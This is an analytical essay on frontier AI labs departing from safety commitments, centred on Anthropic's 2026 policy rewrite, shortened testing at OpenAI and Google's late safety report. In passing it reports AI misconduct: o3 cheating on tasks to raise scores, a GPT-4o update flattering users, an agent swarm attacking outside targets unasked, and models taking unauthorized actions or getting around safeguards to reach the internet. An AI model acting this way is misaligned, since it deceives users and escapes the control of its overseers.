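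Walzer writes that a politician "takes chances for our greater good" that put some of us in danger. Frontier labs do the same on a very large scale, but nobody elected them and the public can't vote them out. It is doubtful how much voters authorise even elected leaders to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such leaders to a debt collector, whose client has hired him to recover money but has not thereby allowed him to torture the debtor. The public has not given labs even that limited authorisation.

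Labs also chose to compete. Walzer thinks private people probably have a right to avoid roles in which they might have to do terrible things. If a company enters the race, raises money to stay in it and then pleads that the race leaves it no choice, its excuse is weaker than that of an official who inherits a war.

High stakes alone don't override all this. In later work Walzer restricted dirty hands to supreme emergencies, in which a community faces something like its own death. Some people at the labs do believe that AI could kill everyone, but a departure would be justified only if it would avert that disaster and milder measures were unavailable. Walzer was sceptical when terrorists called their violence a last resort, suspecting that it was last only "for the sake of the excuse". A lab that hasn't tried a delay or asked its government for help deserves the same suspicion.

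As the cyclist example shows, a company, like anyone else, may still break a promise to prevent a greater harm. But believing that it acts on behalf of humanity doesn't give it any extra freedom to break promises.

### What a company owes afterwards

Suppose a lab has promised that outsiders will test any model with serious hacking ability for eight weeks before its release, and that it will run classifiers that block dangerous requests. An equally capable model without protections then becomes freely available. Defenders urgently need something better, and we will assume the lab is right when it decides to release its own model early.

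A lab should depart from its promise no further than it has to. Under the official comment in the D.C. Code, a seller with a valid excuse must still fulfil the contract as far as circumstances permit. Likewise, if three weeks of testing are feasible, the lab should do all three. It has no reason to switch off the classifiers, because defenders don't need the model to answer criminals. The departure should also cover only hacking, and end on a stated date unless the lab can justify it again.

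The lab should admit before the release that it is departing from its commitment. If it calls the departure an "update", people lose the chance to object while objecting could still help. The explanation has to include the evidence: which rival model the lab has in mind, how well protected that model is, and why a shorter delay or a release to defenders alone wouldn't be enough. If the lab must keep some of this evidence secret, it can show that part to someone independent.

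The lab then has to find out who relied on the promise. A hospital may have chosen the lab's products because of the promised eight weeks of testing. If so, the lab should warn it in advance and let it cancel without charge. An employee who joined because of the pledge might be allowed to leave without losing the shares she was due to receive. Legislators who left testing out of a bill because of the promise are harder to compensate, but the lab can tell them that the voluntary promise has failed and support putting the requirement into law.

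A lab could settle part of what it would owe ahead of time, as Wegematic did when its contract fixed what it would pay for late delivery. The lab might pledge to give a large sum to independent safety research if it ever departs from a named commitment. The sum would have to be painful, because one that was small next to the revenue from an early release would become a fee for breaking promises.

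The last duty, which takes longest to fulfil, is to work to change the conditions that led to the departure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses politicians who inherit an unjust war and can't end it overnight. They may have to continue it for a while, but they must also work to change whatever led to it, and their appeal to necessity "should ring hollow" if they don't. A lab that blames the race for its departure takes on the same obligation. It has to seek agreements with its rivals, help build ways to check compliance, and accept rules that would bind it as well. If it cites competition and then lobbies against a law that would have made its competitors test their models too, it can't use that excuse again.

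## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, tested

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the policy's central promise. It published the new policy with an announcement and the first reports written under the new rules. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the work, defended the result in a long post the same day. Because Anthropic explained itself at unusual length, the rewrite is a good case for testing the arguments about rivals and promises. In November, Anthropic's own progress gave the new rules their first serious test.

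### What changed

The old policy defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level up. Under the version in force in April 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well below the next threshold or the company already had the stricter safeguards in place. In May 2025, Anthropic activated level 3, its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined and had hoped that, by the time it needed them, governments would see the danger and help.

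The table sets out the main changes, drawing mostly on the analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delays only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Level 3 protections | Required | Still required |
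| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Dropped without explanation |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some internal models, and a public roadmap |

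The roadmap is a list of safety goals, such as central records of all critical development work and unconventional research projects on security. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public. If it misses a goal, it suffers some embarrassment but doesn't have to delay a model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky suggests this may motivate people better than the old threat of a delay did. He compares it to a five-kilometre run, which he finishes faster when he is trying to beat his own record than the world record.

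### Why Anthropic did it

One of the three reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, but had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

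The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards the higher levels required might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic writes in the policy that a "collective action problem" drove the change, although the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Kaplan made the same point to *TIME* in a remark about competitors "blazing ahead", which Semafor reported.

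Karnofsky, by contrast, saw the rewrite as "first and foremost" a way to correct design flaws, and he had been pushing for it since February 2025. He was most bothered by an incentive the old policy created. It required Anthropic to pause or slow down if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the top thresholds, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

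A toy example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a company loses 100 if it declares that its model has crossed a threshold. If it keeps quiet and the model has in fact crossed, it loses 30, because outsiders eventually find out. A company that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 18 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet, and it would do so even if it were certain. If declaring instead meant only some extra reporting, a loss of 5, the company should declare as soon as the probability is above one in six. Anthropic chose this remedy of reducing the loss from declaring. Increasing the loss from silence would also have worked. If that loss were 200, the company should declare once it is more than half sure, even with the pause still in force.

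The two explanations aren't fully consistent. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He seems to mean that they wouldn't want a joint pause either. In the payoff tables above, such a company would prefer an all-out race to mutual restraint, so it would have no reason to join a voluntary agreement. Karnofsky was writing for himself, so Anthropic isn't necessarily contradicting itself. But if the policy text is right, the labs need a way to trust one another, whereas if Karnofsky is right, somebody has to compel the unwilling ones.

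### How people received it

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but releasing a model alongside a report admitting that risk is too high probably wouldn't. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about real constraints to a commitment that the company won't follow. Their final verdict depended on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and what other companies did next. They worried that others would copy the retreat without publishing the reports.

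Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thought the old policy had never been worth much. In her view, it had focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots were already doing, and Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). He attributed this to the belief that no rival would act as responsibly, which is the lesser-evil argument.

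On 18 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, a much larger group attacked the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and concludes that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the statement, called the coalition rare in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

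The signatories are a mixed group. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal. Long-standing critics of the AI race, such as Nate Soares and David Krueger, also signed, as did Connor Leahy, who decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, and Christopher Kutz, who wrote *Complicity*. So did people who want AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points to Guillaume Verdon, who promotes accelerating the technology under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

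These people could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and some of them run or have founded competing companies. The statement is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it contains almost no argument, so it is weak evidence about whether the rewrite was wrong. Its preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and says that Anthropic stands out because it presents itself as the safety company. The complaint is thus largely about what Anthropic led people to expect.

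Anthropic announced the February rewrite on its website and explained it to a national magazine, so it is unfair to say the company made the change "quietly." The word better describes what the company did in November.

Anthropic had answered much the same charge after Coxon's resignation. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. Since February, the policy has done so only for the scenarios in Appendix A. In an essay twelve days after the statement, Amodei defended Anthropic's influence on its rivals. This addresses the charge of racing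 but does little to answer the objection that Anthropic broke its pledge.

### The threshold of November 2026

The new policy's most demanding threshold covers automated AI research, and one test for it is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally faster progress, though, and in August Anthropic still estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

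Anthropic then changed its position twice in about two weeks, in documents written for investors, according to Zinner's comparison of the drafts. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

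Under its old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to halt after a finding like this, or use the policy's footnote about careless competitors and say so. It had removed that obligation eight and a half months earlier. Williams and Freund note that the new threshold resembles the old policy's highest threshold for AI research, and Karnofsky writes that declaring the old threshold crossed would have required a pause or slowdown.

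What the finding requires now depends on which part of the policy one reads.

| Provision | What has to be true | Does the finding trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own plans for this threshold | The threshold is met | Yes, but they involve no delay |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Possibly |
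| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it is safe | Very unlikely |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | It applies with or without the finding |

The policy text sets no deadline for carrying out the plans in the first row, such as the logging of all critical development work.

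Only the second row could realistically lead to a compulsory delay. It would apply if Anthropic were close to the models it expects and its rivals clearly were not. The first condition is plausible, since a company that says it has met a threshold because of future models presumably expects them fairly soon. The second looks much harder to meet, because OpenAI needed only weeks to come close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and companies rarely show outsiders how fast their internal research is going. A company in Anthropic's position could nearly always say that it lacked clear evidence of a lead.

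The third row has almost no practical effect. It applies only if every relevant competitor makes a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, which would probably take security against most state hackers. Karnofsky considered Anthropic's own goals of this kind "not close to achievable". If he is right about Anthropic, strong evidence that all its rivals have managed it is unlikely.

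The wording also has a gap. Both duties to delay apply to a *model* that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met because of a trend across models, a day after saying that its newest release had not crossed it. Zinner observes that both statements can be true. But if Anthropic can always say that the company has met the threshold and no particular model has, the duties will never apply to this kind of acceleration. That would be strange, since Anthropic writes that the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. The natural reading is that the models responsible for the expected acceleration count as having crossed the threshold once they are imminent.

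Anthropic left the matter open in the filing, where it promised further reports.

The finding also bears on Karnofsky's perverse incentive. He predicted that the company would be more honest about thresholds once admitting that one had been met no longer meant a pause. Anthropic did then declare one met, on the basis of forecasts, before any single model had clearly crossed it. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had revised the definition twice since February. A company selling shares can also get into legal trouble for hiding important facts. Investors may not have seen the finding as bad news, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. Such a plan may have given Anthropic a reason to announce the threshold early.

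### Would rivals have done the harm anyway?

The replacement argument is strongest here as a case against a long pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the top thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could protect its models from state-backed hackers by then only by pausing, "potentially for years", or by focusing on security so heavily that it would amount to a pause.

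In the earlier example, a model does 10 units of harm a month. If a careless rival is four months behind, a four-month pause would prevent 40 units. A two-year pause would still prevent only 40, because the rival would do the rest of the damage, and it would keep the company out of the race for another twenty months. An open-ended promise to wait for safeguards that may be years away is therefore hard to defend on consequences alone, unless the pause changes what others do.

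Karnofsky expected a lone pause to make things worse. In the climate of early 2026, he thought, it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its rivals raise money and hire. He also suggests that the company leading a race can most credibly propose a truce. This has some merit, because a company that proposes a truce when it is losing invites suspicion. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in other circumstances, which he describes in a private document.

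But the same calculation also counts against Anthropic's change, because a promise to hold back for the first four months was worth making. The old policy, read with its footnote, came close to committing Anthropic to hold back unless a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy keeps a similar commitment only for highly capable models, and only while no competitor will soon have one, so a four-month lead may well be too short to qualify.

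Anthropic also gave little evidence. By the standard of the coal cases, it should have named the substitute and described how well protected it would be, but it wrote that the problem had not arisen yet, and Karnofsky declined to name the companies he thought would exploit a pause. People inside a lab may know things about rivals they can't publish, so their forecast deserves some weight. It deserves less since July, when senior people at several of those rivals asked for ways to slow down together. Karnofsky had said his view of the rivals could change.

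The substitution argument gave Anthropic good reason to limit its promise to the time it held a lead, but little reason to drop the promise more broadly. The argument is even weaker for the November threshold, because a lab that loses control of an AI doing its own research is the main wrongdoer and can't argue that its customers would have gone to another supplier.

### Could Anthropic have given up less?

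Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the footnote when the time came, or dropped it openly and added something in exchange. They prefer the last, partly because a company that relies on the footnote has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until it became hard to follow, and he doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. His objection is that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one aimed at ambitious but achievable goals and the other at making risk very low. He also feared that other developers would learn from a last-minute exception that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought Anthropic would set a better example by revising the policy early and openly and giving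 its reasons.

This is a reasonable argument about timing, but it doesn't show that the revision had to be so large. Anthropic might have withdrawn only the requirements it thought unattainable and kept its promise on the rest. Its best evidence of impossibility is narrow. The RAND report it cites calls "SL5" security currently impossible, but the standard in Anthropic's recommendations to the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky's doubts extend to protection against state-backed hackers in general, but that is his judgement, not RAND's.

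Anthropic could also have offered more in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and a board vote before the company deploys any model above a certain capability. Karnofsky generally objects to firm commitments because the world changes and a company can find itself bound to something useless. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". His objection is a serious one to promising a particular security technology years ahead, but a weak one to promising a board vote, which would require little of the company and is hard to imagine regretting.

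Anthropic could also have made a promise with a time limit, for example to pause for up to six months at each threshold if the safeguards weren't ready. Whether it could afford that depends partly on its finances. Mowshowitz reports from the October prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, but also commitments to buy computing power worth roughly $800 billion. It could survive some months of delay on those reserves, but its commitments mean it might not survive years. The figures date from eight months after the rewrite, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic could promise now than of what it knew in February.

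Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that it lowered none of its existing safeguards, which is more than many companies under pressure would manage. But the promise was about future safeguards, and Anthropic had less drastic options for those.

### Who had relied on the promise?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The most detailed testimony comes from a long reader comment below Karnofsky's post. The reader reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. According to the reader, employees also urged them to hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and said at various events that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it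 couldn't achieve it.

If this is accurate, it matters a good deal under Scanlon's account of promising, because the employees knew their listener wanted assurance and gave it. An employee's remark at a party isn't a company's promise, but a dozen similar remarks suggest that staff generally understood the policy this way, and the company let them repeat it.

The testimony is weaker as evidence of reliance, because the reader heard the employees' promise but sensibly didn't believe it. The reader had told people for years that the security goal was out of reach and that Anthropic would change it before having to meet it.

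Others in the same discussion said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. He has a point, since nobody seems to have published a list. But people seldom announce why they took a job, and Amodei has said that recruits choose Anthropic over competitors because of its responsible practices, so the company can't easily assume that its best-known safety promise attracted nobody.

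The strongest defence is that the promise was always conditional. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, and he quotes METR's first description of them, which already allowed an exception in case others rushed ahead. Under the exception's demanding terms, a company first had to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

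Anthropic avoided those admissions by revising the policy instead of invoking an exception. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was too strong, because it assumed companies could tell when the danger had become severe. He may be right, but then the exception people had read about was narrower than the freedom Anthropic now has, so it can't fully excuse the change.

Nobody could release Anthropic from its commitments on behalf of everyone, but Anthropic could still have asked for objections. It showed drafts privately to some people, according to Karnofsky, but the public first saw the policy on the day it took effect. Announcing it in January and allowing a month for comment would have been a small burden, given that the work had already taken a year.

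Karnofsky accepts part of the blame. He writes that "Anthropic is responsible for" the impression of a binding commitment, which in Walzer's terms is an admission of fault as well as a justification. The admission comes at the top of a post that represents only his own views. Anthropic's announcement, which far more people will have read, describes what the company learned and doesn't mention anyone who had trusted the old pledge.

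### What Anthropic has done since

A company that blames the race for departing from its commitments ought to work to change the race, and Anthropic can point to several steps it has taken. In June it called on AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Amodei and Kaplan backed the July statement asking for ways to slow frontier development, which City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* cites as evidence that Anthropic's leaders want more government oversight. Anthropic has also published the reports it promised, and in late November it delayed training its next model, though only by some weeks.

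Williams and Freund nevertheless argued in the spring that if, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, only common rules can solve the problem, the company should be pressing for them harder than it was. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), goes further in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it can be right to build something this dangerous because one would do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty "to *change the circumstances*", and he accuses Amodei of changing the subject when an interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone.

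The prospectus partly supports this criticism. In Mowshowitz's reading, it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and makes clear that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition may be a genuine offer of the draw Karnofsky had in mind. But if a company rouses the public about a danger in June and treats it as a routine business risk in October, it weakens its own campaign.

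Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to alert the public when a threshold was crossed and take its evidence to governments and other companies. It instead declared its most serious threshold met in a paragraph of a revised share prospectus. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page, though Anthropic had said it would publish more soon. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause because other companies would not join in, and this was its best opportunity so far to ask them to, with evidence of its own.

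## Release and training decisions under pressure

A safety policy is hardest to keep when a model is finished and rivals are about to launch theirs. Some companies in this position have tested faster or published safety reports late, usually without admitting that they were departing from a commitment. Others have held a model back, and what happened to them is the best evidence on whether a lab can do so and stay competitive.

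### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. Some had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason step by step. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

At the White House in 2023, OpenAI agreed to have staff and outsiders test its models before release, and in Seoul it agreed to assess the models' risks. Neither agreement set a minimum testing time, so the company could shorten its tests without clearly breaking its word. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

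That reply could be right. Suppose testers find half of a model's hidden dangers in two months, and each week find the same share of those that remain. In one week they would find about 8 per cent. If automation made the search eight times as fast, they would find nearly half in a week. But an automated test mostly checks for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the worry about GPT-4 was that some of its dangers took time to discover in the first place.

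The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests and attributed the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI didn't give that explanation. It released o3 five days after the article appeared. METR had tested the model for about three weeks, which it called a relatively short time, and found that o3 sometimes cheated on tasks to get a better score.

Nobody appears to have traced serious harm to the shorter tests. A release later that month better shows what can go wrong. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt the new version behaved slightly oddly. The update flattered users to an alarming degree, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI admitted giving more weight to favourable scores and user ratings than to the testers' doubts, so haste may have had little to do with the decision to release it.

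A rival's launch is a poor reason to test less. If o3 has a fault that nobody has looked for, its users will run into it whether or not Google has released a new model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report

Google had also promised at the White House to publish a report with each significant new model, including safety test results. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without such a report. Within days, anyone could use the model for free.

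Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety. She described Google's faster launches as part of an effort to keep up with the industry. This is fairly direct evidence that competition played a part, though she didn't offer it as an excuse for the missing report.

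Google published a six-page document on 16 April, three weeks after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April. The first version didn't mention Google's safety framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

Google's defence depends on calling the model "experimental". If a company can delay a safety report for as long as it keeps that label, its promise to publish binds it only when it chooses. Competition is an even weaker defence here than it was for OpenAI. If Google had finished its tests, as Doshi said, it could have written up the main results in a few days. Only Google could publish or withhold the Gemini report, so the substitution rate for the harm done by withholding it is zero.

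OpenAI denied that it had lowered its standards, and Google said its report wasn't due yet. Neither argued that competition justified a departure. These departures are much smaller than Anthropic's rewrite, but they give outsiders less to examine. A company that denies departing from a commitment doesn't have to name a rival or estimate what the rival would do.

### Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026

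Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in 2022, months before the public saw a chatbot of that quality. It had not yet published a safety framework, so it had no stated commitment to keep. It used the model for safety research instead of selling it, partly because it feared a launch would set off a race.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and their leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots a day apart in February 2023. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed.

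Anthropic held back, and OpenAI started the race a few months later and won the customers. This seems to support the replacement argument, but Anthropic had kept its restraint quiet, so OpenAI was reacting to a launch it expected rather than to Anthropic's actual decision. We can't know whether OpenAI would have waited if Anthropic had announced that decision. Amodei told *TIME* in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right, but that it wasn't clear-cut.

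Anthropic was much more open in April 2026 about holding back Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners through a programme that Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test* calls Project Glasswing. Its policy didn't obviously require this, since the duties to delay in Appendix A concern automated AI research, not hacking. OpenAI then restricted its own comparable model, whereas it had rushed ahead after Anthropic held back quietly. These two cases give a lab some reason to announce its restraint, though they can't establish a pattern, particularly as the models and their dangers were so different.

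The two decisions also affected Anthropic differently. In 2022 it gave up the chance to be first in a market that soon had a hundred million users. In 2026 it still had other models to sell, and its partners could use Mythos Preview.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind about slowing AI development. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers could use the time gained from a slowdown to study these problems directly.

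Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

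Both companies had already briefly paused some training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in August and was its first for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that they had to meet set criteria before returning. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained internet access.

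Since both companies had just seen their models misbehave, these stops may have been repair work. Amodei presented the steps he announced on 30 November differently. He wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend) than it then had. Some early headlines ran the steps together, but they hold back different things:

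- Training. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
- Release. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this pushed back some launches.
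- Internal use. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- Research. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also agreed to admit embedded evaluators. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

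Amodei called the steps voluntary, though Appendix A may have required some of them.

### Two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how soon AI could take over its own development, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

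The estimate comes from a computer model of AI research in which better AI speeds up the work that produces the next AI. The forecasters compare when the simulated AI reaches a milestone with and without the delay. Their results vary widely with the assumptions, so they report the median. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes two of the model's assumptions: computing power grows along a fixed path, and AI gets steadily better at "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

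The six-week delay sets Anthropic back by a few days, mainly because the company stopped one training run and not its research. Suppose the next model would make that research 6 per cent faster. If the model arrives 42 days late, the company loses roughly 0.06 × 42, or about two and a half days of research. Meanwhile, its scientists can improve the methods they will use when training starts in January.

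The 14-day wait is shorter, but it could achieve more because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate isn't an independent check on Lifland's. They explain that the delay isn't longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

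Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stronger measure: a cap of 15 per cent on the share of computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
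| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | The rapid acceleration of AI research | About a year |

These figures look more precise than they are. In ronbodkin's own related model, assuming that AI would be slower to learn which results have real value moved the date when it outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers because it follows from how much research each measure stops. Only the cap comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, and Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

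But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, which days of postponement don't measure. If 100 people worked on safety for the six weeks instead of on new capabilities, they would add about twelve person-years of work. If that work prevented the theft of the model's weights, the delay would be worth far more than three days.

The small estimate also weakens the claim that restraint is ruinous. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may well lose six weeks of sales of its next model, but if its research falls only three days behind, it keeps nearly all of a two-month lead.

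### What a leader can spare

Anthropic's record makes it hard to believe that a leading lab can't show any restraint without falling behind. It gave up the first chatbot launch, withheld Mythos Preview and refused the Pentagon's terms, and it stayed at the frontier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the November delay. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, since Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have raised the price. But investors evidently didn't consider a six-week delay disastrous.

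It isn't certain how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

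A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But a delay could still raise it. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 per cent. If six weeks of safety work would raise the 80 per cent to 85, the delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by less than 10 percentage points. If the work would raise it only to 81 per cent, the limit is about 2.4 points. A lab that believes it is the safest therefore still has to ask how much each week of delay would achieve and how much of its lead it would use up.

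A lab that trails its rivals has less room to delay a release. A lab that is eight weeks ahead can wait six weeks and still launch two weeks before its nearest rival. If the rival waits instead, it falls fourteen weeks behind and may lose customers who were about to switch. A lab's finances also affect whether it can wait. Anthropic could go without sales in 2022 because investors had given it $580 million that spring, and it announced the November delay eleven days after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay also left the company's current models on sale. A smaller company with one product and a few months of cash could truthfully say that the same delay might put it out of business.

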